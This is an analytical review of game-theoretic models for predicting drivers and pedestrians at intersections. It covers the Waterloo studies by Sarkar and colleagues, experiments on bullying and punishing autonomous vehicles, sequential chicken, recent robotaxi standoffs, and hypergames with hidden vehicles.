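The thesis added five models based on belief in rule-following, but this addition cannot explain the reversal, because an AIC of −268 would still have been better than −225. The Nash models' own results became much worse, although both versions describe the same recordings, number of games, and weights on safety and progress.

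At least one part of the utility function changed between the 2021 paper and the thesis. The paper bases the safe gap between vehicles on the driver's task, such as a left or right turn, while the thesis bases it on the type of collision that would happen if the gap closed. This changes the payoffs for conflicts between vehicles, and therefore the losses the researchers use to estimate precision, so precision values from the two versions are not comparable. It is unclear how much of the reversal this change explains. A revised abstract of the 2021 paper gives the thesis's conclusion, but some copies of the full text still give the original one.

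The AIC values are also hard to interpret on their own. A model with a single precision of 22, about the highest average in the thesis, would have an AIC of about −52,500 over 12,526 decisions. The published values are only in the hundreds, so they must be on another scale, and their order is more informative than the differences between them.

In both comparisons, the models with the lowest AIC used the prototype trajectory together with the extremes of each manoeuvre. Both also gave mixed evidence on how to solve the trajectory games, since maxmax had the highest precision but maxmin had the lowest AIC.

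Sarkar and Czarnecki's 2021 paper and the thesis disagree about whether an AV can save computation by considering only one trajectory, or prototype, per manoeuvre. In the 2021 paper, the Nash model with a single prototype was the worst of 25 models at predicting held-out choices, and Sarkar and Czarnecki recommended a simpler model of reasoning for planners that lack the computing power to consider more. The thesis concludes that using a single prototype reduces performance only slightly.

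### Why simple rules predicted more manoeuvres

An AV often needs a single prediction of what another driver will do, so Sarkar also counted how often each model predicted the right manoeuvre, using the versions with one prototype trajectory. A plain rule-based model, which assumes that drivers do what the traffic rules require, was right 78% of the time. The best game model, in which a driver responds to the belief that others follow the rules, was right 75% of the time.

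The rule-based model was better at predicting when drivers would wait for oncoming vehicles and pedestrians, and the game models at predicting whether a driver would follow the car ahead into the intersection.

Sarkar attributes the overall result to the many recorded moments that involve no strategic choice. For example, a driver still approaching the intersection mostly follows the car in front. A rule describes such moments well, and a game adds opportunities for error. An average over all moments can therefore hide a model's advantage in the few seconds when two drivers have to settle who goes first.

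The precision estimates depend heavily on the situation. The table gives their averages from the thesis for two models, which both use maxmax in the trajectory games and include extreme trajectories.

| Next change of the traffic light | Nash with quantal errors | Response to belief in rule-following |
|---|---|---|
| To green, in less than 10 s | 28 | 103 |
| To green, in 10 s or more | 22 | 77 |
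| To yellow or red, in less than 10 s | 11 | 25 |
| To yellow or red, in 10 s or more | 8 | 15 |

For the model based on belief in rule-following, precision is almost seven times as high just before the light turns green as in the middle of the green phase. Within any one row, the two models' precisions differ by a factor of two to four. Precision is highest while the light is red, when many drivers can only wait, and lowest while it is green and turning drivers have to judge gaps in the traffic. High precision may therefore mean that a situation was easy, and an AV that applied an average precision to a left turn on green would overestimate how predictable other drivers are.

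The 2021 paper also found more variation between situations than between models, and no model was best in every situation. When drivers accelerated or braked aggressively, a model in which they optimistically follow maxmax had a slightly higher precision than the Nash model, 118 against 105. When they did not, the Nash model had the higher precision, 65 against 60. No single kind of game fit the timing measurements by Li and colleagues either.

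### Mistakes or different preferences

In both comparisons, the researchers chose the weights in the utilities used to judge drivers. If a driver cares more about progress than these weights imply, the model counts a reasonable choice as an error.

In the earlier example, a car can wait or turn in front of an accelerating car. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. With equal weights, waiting is worth 0.3 and turning 0.05, so a driver who turns appears to have made a mistake that lowers the total score by 0.25. With a weight of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on progress, waiting is worth 0.22 and turning 0.43, so the same driver has chosen the best action. The recording doesn't show whether the driver made a mistake or gave progress more weight.

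Sarkar argues that if the utilities are fixed in advance, any model can explain any behaviour, however wrong its utilities are, because the differences can be attributed to error. A low precision may then reflect bad driving, a bad solution concept or bad weights. The cause matters for an AV's predictions, because a driver who turned by mistake is probably less likely to do it again than one who prefers to take such gaps.

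### Estimating what drivers want

In a later chapter of the thesis, Sarkar infers the utilities that would explain drivers' choices. He calls a weight or safety threshold rationalisable if it makes the observed choice optimal under a given solution concept. Sarkar and colleagues published this work in 2023.

They used recordings from three places and kept only moments with a real choice to make:

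- 1,667 games at the Waterloo intersection, each between a car about to turn and a car going straight
- 2,441 games with cars about to enter a roundabout
- 288 games with cars approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk

Drivers chose between two manoeuvres, waiting and proceeding. The table shows the share of games in which some weight or threshold could explain the driver's choice.

| Solution concept | Weights, all three places | Threshold, intersection | Threshold, roundabout | Threshold, crosswalk |
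|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 68% | 97% | 100% |
| Maxmax | 100% | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Maxmin | 100% | 72% | 57% | 64% |

The perfect result for weights is weak evidence, because some weight will explain either choice whenever waiting is safer and proceeding makes more progress. Putting all the weight on safety explains why a driver waits, and putting it all on progress explains why a driver proceeds.

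A threshold can fail, so its results are more informative. At roundabouts and crosswalks, Nash explains far more choices than the two simple rules that ignore other people's utilities. The Nash test checks whether a choice was a best response to what the others actually did, so this result suggests that drivers there anticipated or observed the other road users' actions. At the intersection, the two simple rules did slightly better than Nash.

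The estimated weights cluster near zero and one. Sarkar takes this to mean that drivers usually concentrate on either safety or progress rather than balancing the two. However, the estimation method favours extreme weights. Many weights can explain the same choice, and the method selects the one that gives the chosen action the highest utility. If the driver in the example waits, any safety weight from 39% to 100% explains the choice, and the method selects 100%, even for a driver who gives safety a weight of 40% on every trip. If the driver turns, any weight from 0% to 39% explains the choice, and the method selects 0%.

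The estimated thresholds average near zero, which corresponds to the typical safe gap. Sarkar and colleagues regard them as more stable than the weights because they differ less between slow and fast vehicles. But the method may contribute to this result too. Any threshold from −0.9 to 1 explains why the driver in the example waits, and when a range of thresholds fits, their graphs use its midpoint, in this case 0.05. A wide range is therefore plotted as a value close to zero, even though little can be inferred from it about the driver.

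Both versions of the study, the thesis and the 2023 publication, report that faster vehicles had lower safety weights, but they differ on safety thresholds. In the thesis, faster vehicles had higher thresholds where there was a significant difference, while in the 2023 publication they had lower ones. The lower weights may arise because a car already moving fast is more likely to proceed, and the method gives drivers who proceed a low safety weight.

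### Predicting new choices with estimated utilities

Sarkar and colleagues next tested whether the estimates help predict new choices. They used a regression tree, which makes predictions through a series of simple splits in the data, to predict a driver's weight or threshold from the location, task, speed and assumed solution concept. They trained the tree on 80% of the games and used its predictions to build the payoffs for the rest, again with 30 random divisions of the games.

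This improved accuracy for every solution concept over weighting safety and progress equally. With equal weights, the game models had done no better than chance in some settings, including the crosswalk. Estimated weights worked best at the intersection and the roundabout, and estimated thresholds at the crosswalk. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that thresholds suit situations where drivers are especially cautious.

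The improvement shows how much the utilities matter, but not how much the game contributes. The estimated weight nearly records what the driver did, since it is near one for drivers who waited and near zero for those who proceeded. A tree that predicts this weight from speed and task has therefore nearly predicted the manoeuvre already, and the game then converts the weight back into an action. This might explain why the gain appeared under every solution concept. A fairer test would add a tree that predicts waiting or proceeding directly from the same information.

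Pure rule-following performed best in the earlier test of manoeuvre prediction but did badly in this one. The change supports Sarkar's view that games are most useful when drivers have a strategic choice. However, the rule in this test was also much cruder. It predicted that the driver would always wait for other vehicles or pedestrians, so it was wrong whenever a driver took a gap. Traffic simulators commonly use gap-acceptance rules, under which a driver proceeds if the gap is large enough, and such a rule would have been a stronger baseline.

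In the thesis, adding extreme trajectories to the prototype consistently improved predictions only for cars going straight through the intersection. With thresholds at the crosswalk, the prototype alone was sometimes more accurate. Sarkar suggests that strategic models given extreme options sometimes predict extreme behaviour that drivers do not show.

### Newer tests against simulators and learned models

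The Waterloo studies mainly predict manoeuvres, while Khakpour and colleagues tested whether a game can reproduce whole trajectories, using recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C. They treat Nash equilibrium as a way to compute how conflicts resolve and do not claim that drivers solve games.

The researchers fitted parameters for 819 vehicles, and the game model reproduced those vehicles' positions with an average error of 1 metre. This measures the model's flexibility more than its ability to predict, because the parameters were fitted to the same trajectories. For 96 other vehicles, the researchers gave the model only the route, as a traffic simulator would, and the average error was 7.42 metres.

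They compared the game with four alternatives by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set.

| Alternative | How it treats other vehicles | Extra error compared with the game |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator | Follows fixed driving rules, adjusted to the recordings | 3.61 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Learns a driver's costs but not how others respond to the driver | 0.93 m |
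| Same model, independent drivers | Each vehicle plans separately | 0.33 m |
| Same model, cooperative drivers | The vehicles plan together | 0.32 m |

The game was significantly more accurate than all four. Its large advantage over SUMO shows that a detailed model of drivers' goals can predict movement better than a good set of rules, even though rules predicted manoeuvres well in Waterloo. Most of that advantage does not come from game theory, because the last two alternatives use the same cost terms for speed, comfort and safety as the game and differ only in how the vehicles' plans depend on one another. Replacing them with a game reduced the error by about a third of a metre, or roughly 4% of the 7.42 metres.

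This small average may hide larger effects in encounters where drivers have to negotiate. Distelzweig and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations, where predicting reactions clearly improved scores in lane changes but barely improved them in a broader set of scenarios. A difference of a third of a metre can also matter much more where two paths cross than on an empty road.

Inverse reinforcement learning could also supply the utilities of a game. Sarkar and colleagues point out that its usual form estimates one person's preferences at a time, and that the score it recovers may not separate safety from progress. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) combines inverse reinforcement learning with a strategic model of error-prone drivers to predict cut-ins, so the utilities come from observed behaviour rather than the designer's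 assumptions.

Much recent work on predicting traffic uses no utilities. In imitation learning, which Rahmani and colleagues review, a model learns directly from recorded pairs of situations and actions. They note that traditional rule-based simulators reproduce important features of overall traffic but do not capture the variety of individual drivers well, which is one reason for the interest in learned models.

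Direct comparisons between games and the strongest learned models are still scarce. Sarkar reports that the trajectories in his games were about as close to the real ones as those from leading machine-learning predictors. But he compared only the trajectories' lengths, and he picked the closest trajectory after seeing what the driver had done. The result shows that the games included realistic options, but a predictor has to choose among such options before the driver acts.

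Khakpour and colleagues' comparison also leaves out the simulated drivers that other researchers have trained on very large datasets, though they acknowledge that these drivers behave realistically on public benchmarks. They argue for using a game because its parameters have a meaning. A researcher can set the weight on avoiding conflicts to meet a safety target, but can't control a large learned model this way through its parameters. However, the recordings do not determine the value of that weight for individual drivers.

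## Yielding, insisting and deadlock

Sarkar and Czarnecki's games each cover one round of choices, and a new game starts every second. Drivers often need several rounds to settle who goes first. For example, both cars may stop, edge forward at the same time, and then stop again.

Restarting the game can produce a series of choices, such as waiting and then going, but within a single game a driver cannot plan to wait and then go if the other car also waits. Edging forward to see how the other driver reacts also has no value as a test, because the driver who edges forward could use what they learn only in a later game.

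A standstill is harder still to represent, because two cars that have waited for 20 seconds have the same positions and speeds as two cars that have just stopped. A planner that considers only the present state, and always makes the same choice in the same state, will therefore keep waiting. It can break the deadlock by taking into account how long it has waited or by choosing at random. Suppose each car independently moves off with probability p in each one-second round. One car then moves off alone in a fraction 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) of standstills. Raising p from 10% to 50% shortens the average standstill from about five seconds to 1.3 seconds, but it increases the share in which both cars move at once from 5% to a third.

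### Priority and response

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, classify behaviour over several rounds. They consider whether a road user first follows the right-of-way rule, and whether that road user later changes speed or path in response to others. The taxonomy covers places with a fixed point of conflict, such as intersections and roundabouts, but not lane changes. It has three main categories:

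- Adherence: a road user with right of way starts to go. If somebody cuts across, a responsive road user slows down, stops or speeds up to clear the way, while an unresponsive one continues as before.
- Relinquishment: a road user with right of way waits for the other to go. If the other also waits, a responsive road user reclaims priority, while an unresponsive one keeps waiting.
- Violation: a road user without right of way starts to go. If the other insists on priority, a responsive road user stops or hurries out of the way, while an unresponsive one carries on.

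Some road users accelerate unusually hard at the start to discourage others. Sarkar and colleagues call this assertive if the road user has right of way and aggressive otherwise. Either side can also take a different path. For example, a pedestrian can walk behind a car that is blocking the crosswalk.

The taxonomy is applied to a planner by writing each road user's choices as a sequence of "wait" and "proceed" and matching the sequence to a pattern.

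| Sequence | With right of way | Without right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Waits throughout | Unresponsive relinquishment | Unresponsive adherence |
| Waits, then proceeds | Responsive relinquishment | Responsive adherence |
| Proceeds throughout | Unresponsive adherence | Unresponsive violation |
| Proceeds, then waits | Responsive adherence | Responsive violation |
| Proceeds aggressively throughout | Unresponsive assertive adherence | Unresponsive aggressive violation |
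| Proceeds aggressively, then waits | Responsive assertive adherence | Responsive aggressive violation |

For a road user without right of way, adherence means waiting, because that is what the rule requires.

Suppose a pedestrian with right of way steps onto a crosswalk just as a car begins to turn across it. Both stop, and both are still waiting a round later. Each has played the sequence proceed, wait, wait, which is responsive adherence for the pedestrian and responsive violation for the driver. Sarkar and colleagues treat this deadlock as a temporary outcome, not a strategy. Either can end it by going first or by taking another path. In their example, the pedestrian walks around the back of the car.

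Suppose a car turning right has priority over an oncoming car turning left, and both drivers play wait, wait, proceed. The right-turning driver gave up priority and then reclaimed it, which is responsive relinquishment. The left-turning driver obeyed the rule and then accepted what looked like an offer to go first, which is responsive adherence. Each has a good reason to go, but they set off at the same time. Because their movements are identical, an AV that ignored right of way could not tell that the first driver waited out of courtesy and the second because the rule required it.

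The mapping uses only a road user's own sequence, so it cannot establish what caused a change. A driver who stops to pick up a dropped phone counts as responsive. A pedestrian who speeds up to clear the way counts as unresponsive, although the written definition includes speeding up as a response. The patterns also exclude one of the paper's own examples of responsive assertive adherence, in which a driver starts an aggressive turn and finishes it normally once the other car gives way. The pattern for that category requires at least one wait, and this driver never waits.

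### Two planners in the same encounters

Sarkar and colleagues used the taxonomy to compare two kinds of planner at a simulated New York intersection. In one scenario, a pedestrian with right of way has just begun to cross in front of a right-turning car. In the other, a right-turning car has priority over a left-turning one. The road users chose among trajectories every 1.3 seconds over a four-second horizon. They observed the earlier rounds before choosing again, so the rest of the game after each round was a true subgame, which was not the case in the trajectory games for the right turn on red.

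Each road user had one of five levels of risk tolerance, which set the safety threshold in the utility function. All road users knew each other's risk tolerance. Going without right of way lowered the safety score by 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. Combining the risk levels with different starting speeds gave 1,250 games between the pedestrian and the car and 2,500 between the two cars.

One planner used level-1 reasoning with quantal errors, at a precision of 1, and assumed that the other road user followed maxmax. The second planner used an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating at any point in the game.

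| Encounter | Outcome | Level-1 planner | Approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and car | Pedestrian crosses, car waits | About 30% of games, the most common outcome | Under 10% |
| Pedestrian and car | Both wait throughout | Frequent | Frequent |
| Two cars | Car with priority waits, the other goes | Frequent | Frequent |
| Two cars | Car with priority starts but gives way, the other goes | Less common | More common |

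The equilibrium model therefore rarely produced the outcome that traffic rules prescribe for the pedestrian and the car. These shares come from an artificial mix of speeds and risk levels, so they do not predict how often each outcome would occur on a real street.

Under level-1 reasoning, the standstills arise as they did in the right-turn matrix, where each driver waited because they expected the other to go. In the equilibrium model, the tolerance of 0.1 may contribute to them. If 100 metres of progress earns the full score of 1, as in Sarkar and Czarnecki's utility, a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second for four seconds gains only 0.06. This is less than the tolerance, so standing still could count as close enough to optimal.

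Road users with right of way were more often unresponsive than responsive under both planners. With three rounds, only two of the eight possible sequences of waiting and proceeding are unresponsive, so random choices would have made road users responsive more often. None of the simulated road users was distracted, so holding a steady course can be a deliberate choice as well as a sign of inattention.

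Risk tolerance also affected how the car with priority responded when a left-turning car insisted on going. Responsive adherence was most common at the second-lowest level of tolerance, since more cautious drivers seldom claimed priority and bolder ones did not back down. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that an AV could use this behaviour to estimate a driver's risk tolerance, but the link comes from simulated utilities and would need testing on people.

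### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

A reputation for yielding works like a leader's commitment in a Stackelberg game, except that it helps the follower. Suppose the straight-through car in the right-turn matrix is an AV that always slows down in a conflict. A turning driver who knows this gets a payoff of 1 by proceeding, 0.75 by making a rolling stop and 0 by stopping. The driver therefore proceeds, although the AV has right of way, and the AV gets 0.2. If the AV had sped up and the driver, expecting this, had stopped, the AV would have got 0.75.

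In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2016) applies this reasoning to crosswalks. He imagines dense city centres in 2050 that are gridlocked despite their self-driving cars. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, his model suggests that pedestrians will act with impunity because AVs avoid risk by design. He thinks this could bring a beneficial shift towards neighbourhoods built around walking, but that it also disadvantages AVs and could slow their adoption.

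The argument depends on people recognising AVs. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians may wait if they are unsure who or what is driving. Suppose, in the matrix, that a share q of straight-through cars always slow down, the rest speed up, and the turning driver cannot tell them apart. Proceeding is then worth 2q − 1 and a rolling stop is worth 0.4 + 0.35q, so proceeding is better only if q is above about 85%. If conspicuous roof sensors identify a car as one that yields, q is effectively 100% for that car, however few AVs there are in the city.

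Some people do exploit this. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo robotaxis (driverless taxis) at stop signs, even when they have right of way. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that cautious driving made the cars easy to cut off, and one said that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield. These anecdotes do not establish how often this happens or whether the same drivers also cut off cautious humans.

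### Punishment on a one-lane bridge

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studied exploitation in an online experiment. A participant and a virtual AV approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

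In the control group, the AV backed off the bridge whenever the participant took it out of turn. Sixteen of the 18 participants forced it to give way at least once, and all 16 did so again. Only 32% of the group called their own driving fair.

For the other group, the AV followed the rules until a participant took advantage of it, then punished that participant in the next round. It used what Cooper and colleagues call a Stackelberg punishment. The AV chooses a policy π that solves

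maximise V_AV(π, b(π)) subject to V_human(π, b(π)) ≤ θ,

where b(π) is the human's best response, V is each side's expected reward, and θ is a cap on the human's reward. Without the cap, this is an ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the AV always takes the bridge first, even when it has no right to. The harshest punishment would block the human forever. Cooper and colleagues set θ at two cents, so the AV blocked the bridge for 18 seconds and then crossed. If the participant followed the rules in the punishment round, the AV cooperated again in the round after it.

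In this group, 31 of 37 participants took advantage of the AV at least once, but 14 of them stopped after the first time. The difference from the control group was statistically significant, but it may partly reflect the AV's horn, which sounded during bullying and throughout each punishment. Cooper and colleagues found that participants did not understand the AV's behaviour without the horn, and they did not test the effects of the horn and the punishment separately.

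The punishment probably worked because it costs a driver much more than bullying gains. In the simplified game used to compute the policy, a human earns about 12 cents by going first and 10 cents by letting the AV cross promptly, so bullying gains about two cents. The punishment costs at least eight cents in the next round. A driver who cares only about money would therefore stop bullying if the chance of punishment exceeded one in four.

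City drivers rarely meet the same AV 20 times in a row. A fleet could share number plate records, but it would have to track people, and it might punish someone who had borrowed the car. Blocking a road also delays the AV's own passengers and everybody behind them. Cooper and colleagues do not settle how such a policy would work alongside a real car's safety systems.

### Small risks as threats

A pedestrian may meet a particular AV only once, so a threat of later punishment has little effect. Charles Fox and colleagues proposed a game called sequential chicken, in which the threat is part of the encounter. At every step, each player either slows down or continues. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) summarises the model.

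The version in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* divides both paths into squares. In each turn, a player moves one square (slow) or two (fast). The players collide if both are within one square of the crossing point. With y and x as their remaining distances, the value of a position is the Nash equilibrium value of a small matrix:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
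| **AV slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **AV fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

Each entry is the value of the next position, so the game can be solved backwards from the crossing point. Every utility is in seconds, so a crash penalty of 100 means a player would accept a 100-second delay to avoid a crash.

Suppose both players are three squares from the crossing point. If both move fast, they collide. If both move slowly, they will be two squares away, and every choice from there leads to a collision. They have to choose differently but cannot agree on who slows down, so in the mixed equilibrium each slows down about half the time. They seldom reach this point, because usually one has already slowed down while the other did not, which settles who goes first. In every earlier round, each player keeps some probability of continuing, so a pedestrian can never be certain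 that the AV will yield.

A tiny collision risk can be enough to deter a pedestrian from going first. If going first saves five seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, any risk above five in a million is enough. But if pedestrians went first anyway in a million encounters at that risk, the AVs would hit about five of them. Camara and Fox suggest a milder threat, the discomfort of having a car intrude on one's personal space. If a pedestrian would give up 50 seconds to avoid a close pass, a more than 10% chance of a close pass outweighs the five seconds saved.

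The researchers tested the model with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and its passenger could cut the power at any time. Participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them down too. In 57% of the moments when a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet, the pedestrian eventually went first.

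The model reproduced pedestrians becoming more likely to yield as they approached, but only when a crash counted as no worse than a three-second delay. People value their lives more than that. The participants may have been avoiding an uncomfortable near miss, or relying on the slow speed and the passenger's emergency-stop switch to protect them. The passenger made three emergency stops, all for participants who were exploiting their knowledge that the vehicle would stop. They said afterwards that they had been testing the switch and would have been less aggressive without it.

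The experiment is therefore a weak basis for setting how much of a threat a vehicle should pose on a public road. The vehicle's program equated a crash with losing 100 seconds, over 30 times the value that fitted the pedestrians' behaviour. A model that equates a crash with losing three seconds could not describe people facing a car at city speed.

### Objections to a threatening car

A threat deters only people who notice and understand it, but a child or an adult looking the other way faces the same risk. In an extension of sequential chicken to unequal players, the stronger player yields less often and the weaker player's behaviour stays the same. An AV that followed this equilibrium would go first more often because the pedestrian is easier to hurt.

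A threat of collision is also hard to make credible. Once a pedestrian has stepped into the road, braking has the highest payoff for an AV designed to value human life. Its threat to continue is therefore empty, and subgame perfection rules out equilibria that rely on empty threats. Designers could make the threat credible only by preventing the AV from braking in some cases where it otherwise could, and the public would have to know they had done so.

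Changing Lanes' opinion piece *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* takes exploitation seriously but rejects physical deterrence as illegal and counterproductive, because it would eventually harm an innocent person. It considers automated fines politically unrealistic and separate lanes slow to build. It prefers social disapproval, helped by a loud alarm or a remote operator speaking through a loudspeaker. This could work against someone who deliberately blocks a car, but an alarm each time a pedestrian steps out early would soon become a nuisance.

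An AV with right of way can be assertive without threatening anybody by starting to move early enough for others to notice, while keeping enough distance to stop. In the taxonomy, this is responsive adherence. It helps with drivers who are unsure what the AV will do, and gives them a reason to wait other than danger. It does not deter people who know that the AV will stop if they keep going. Even mild assertiveness raises questions of liability. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* points out that fault becomes harder to assign if an AV enters a gap that a human might have declined.

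### Robotaxis since 2025

Waymo has made its cars less deferential. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), product manager Chris Ludwick says the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, can now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would.

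Bindley also describes less welcome changes. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Another began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian was clear of its front end. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, but that figure covers all of its driving, so it does not isolate the effect of the new style. It is also unclear from the style whether the cars plan with a game, because changing the weight given to progress could produce the same behaviour.

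In November 2026, a Waymo tried to get past a line of police cars that was holding back traffic on a California freeway while a crew cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening, hesitated, and fell back when officers closed the gap. In the taxonomy, this is a responsive violation. The car avoided a collision by reacting to the officers, but it should not have tried to pass. A planner's game is wrong if it treats police cars as ordinary players with whom the planner can negotiate for a gap.

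According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month after several incidents, including this one. The company then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its robotaxis for a software update, citing closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

Stopping can cause harm too. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), Waymo and emergency officials confirmed that a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. A utility function that includes only the gap between vehicles and the AV's own progress does not account for the ambulance's delay.

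Robotaxis have also blocked one another. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a December 2025 video of three Waymos standing still on a residential street. According to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*, someone who appeared to be a company technician eventually moved one of them. Two of the cars had touched, and Waymos are designed to stop after unexpected contact, so this may have been a safety stop rather than a failed negotiation. Even so, the incident shows that cars in the same fleet cannot always clear a blockage themselves.

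A standoff in Austin in October 2026 looks more like a true deadlock. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) includes a video of a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon Zoox robotaxi facing one another. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room (cited in 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026). The street was narrow, with parked cars on both sides, and the three companies' cars had no way to agree on the order in which to go. The next month, another Cybercab got stuck after a Waymo turned into the wrong lane (Alvarez, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, 2026).

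The Cybercab's readiness to yield was not enough to resolve the October standoff. On a narrow street, one vehicle has to back into a space large enough to let the others pass, and the others have to wait until it gets there. If a car moves forward as soon as another reverses, it can fill the space that both of them need. A matrix with only "wait" and "proceed" cannot represent this coordinated reversing and waiting, so a planner would also need options to reverse and pull aside, and a horizon long enough to include the whole exchange.

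## Road users who are hidden, inattentive or left out of the game

The games described so far assume that road users can detect one another, as the robotaxis in the Austin standoff could. They also assume what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows who is playing, which actions each player has and what each player wants, and knows that the others know it too. Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021), in *I Know You Can't See Me*, point out that blocked views, distraction and inattention undermine this assumption, because a driver may not know that a conflicting vehicle is there.

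Suppose the straight-through car in the right-turn matrix is an AV, and a truck hides it from the turning driver. The driver sees an empty road and proceeds. If the AV relies on its right of way and assumes the driver is playing the same game, it expects the driver to stop, so it speeds up and both get −1. Each chose correctly given the game they believed they were playing. If the AV recognised that the driver could not see it, it would slow down and get 0.2.

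### Hypergames and hidden vehicles

A hypergame lets each player have their own view of the game, including who else is playing. Kahn and colleagues use three levels.

| Level | Views of the game | Meaning for hidden vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone shares one view | All drivers see all vehicles, as if vehicles were transparent |
| 1 | Views differ, but nobody takes this into account | Drivers ignore the spaces they cannot see |
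| 2 | A player knows that the others' views may differ | An AV works out what each driver cannot see |

Kahn and colleagues used hypergames to find situations in which a game-theoretic planner would crash because one vehicle blocks the view of another. They started from the Waterloo recordings and worked in steps:

1. Take a recorded moment in which a car is turning left across oncoming traffic or turning right.
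2. Add an artificial vehicle at a plausible position and speed, and trace lines of sight to check whether it hides any vehicle from another.
3. For each driver, set up a game that contains only the vehicles this driver can see. Solve it with Nash equilibrium for manoeuvres and maxmax for trajectories.
4. Combine the trajectories that the drivers chose in their separate games, and look for collisions.

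They measure the risk caused by the blocked view as

risk = S(everyone sees everyone) − S(each driver sees only the visible vehicles),

where S is the smallest gap between the vehicles' trajectories. Because the measure is a difference, it does not show on its own how dangerous a situation is. If the gap falls from 30 metres to 10, the risk is 20, although nobody comes close. If it falls from 3 metres to zero, the risk is only 3, but the vehicles collide.

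The recordings alone contained 1,534 scenes with a hidden vehicle, and two of them led to a simulated crash. With artificial vehicles, there were 105,914 scenes and 80 crashes. The share of scenes that ended in a crash was no higher, so the method found more crashes because it tested far more scenes.

In 69 of the 80 crashes, a driver followed another vehicle through a left turn without being able to see the oncoming traffic. Kahn and colleagues call this "tagging on" and say it commonly causes real crashes. On average, the two drivers could see each other for only 1.65 seconds before impact. An average driver needs 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to react, which leaves at most 0.35 seconds for braking. Even hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would slow the car by only about 10 kilometres per hour in that time.

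These results are not estimates of how often such crashes happen, because every simulated driver treats hidden space as empty, while many real drivers would wait. The method also requires the positions of all vehicles, which a tester has but an AV may not. An AV could use the risk measure to recognise that two cars it can see are hidden from each other. If a car is hidden from the AV, the AV would need to get that car's position from another vehicle or a roadside sensor.

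### Drivers who have not noticed the AV

An inattentive driver may have a clear view of the AV and still not notice it. A best response depends on what a player expects the others to do, and this driver has no expectations about the AV. They drive as if the AV were absent, so nothing it does will change their choice until they notice it.

Quantal response does not solve this problem, because a driver can avoid a dangerous error only if they know about the danger. At a precision of 5, the formula predicts that a turning driver will pull out in front of an accelerating car in about 0.02% of encounters. If 1% of drivers have not noticed the car and all of them proceed, the actual rate is about 40 times as high.

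Lowering the precision to about 2.6 would reproduce the overall rate of 1%, but it would describe every driver as slightly erratic, when in this example nearly all are careful and a few are certain to go. An AV should treat these as two groups, because it can learn which group a driver belongs to. Suppose 95% of attentive drivers would have begun to slow down by now. If a driver has not slowed, the probability that they are inattentive rises from 1% to about 17%.

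If attentive drivers stop and inattentive ones proceed, the crash penalty in the matrix is so small that speeding up still has a higher expected payoff than maintaining speed until the chance of inattention exceeds 22%.

### Communication and the human-factors critique

Road users who have noticed each other can communicate. For example, a driver can glance, wave or brake early to let a pedestrian know it is safe to cross. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) argue that game theory leaves this communication out. Players in a standard game know each other's utilities, at least in part, so they can predict each other's actions from their current positions and speeds. They don't need to communicate or remember how the other driver moved a few seconds ago.

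Siebinga and colleagues also object that games assume rational players and that most traffic games offer only a few discrete actions. Hierarchical games can partly meet the first objection by using quantal response and the second by including trajectories. The objection about communication is harder to answer. Some planners estimate another driver's utilities from recent movements, but they treat those movements as evidence, not as deliberate messages.

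Siebinga and colleagues propose an alternative in which each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be over the next few seconds. The driver updates this belief by watching the other car, without needing to know what the other driver wants, and changes the plan only when the perceived risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold.

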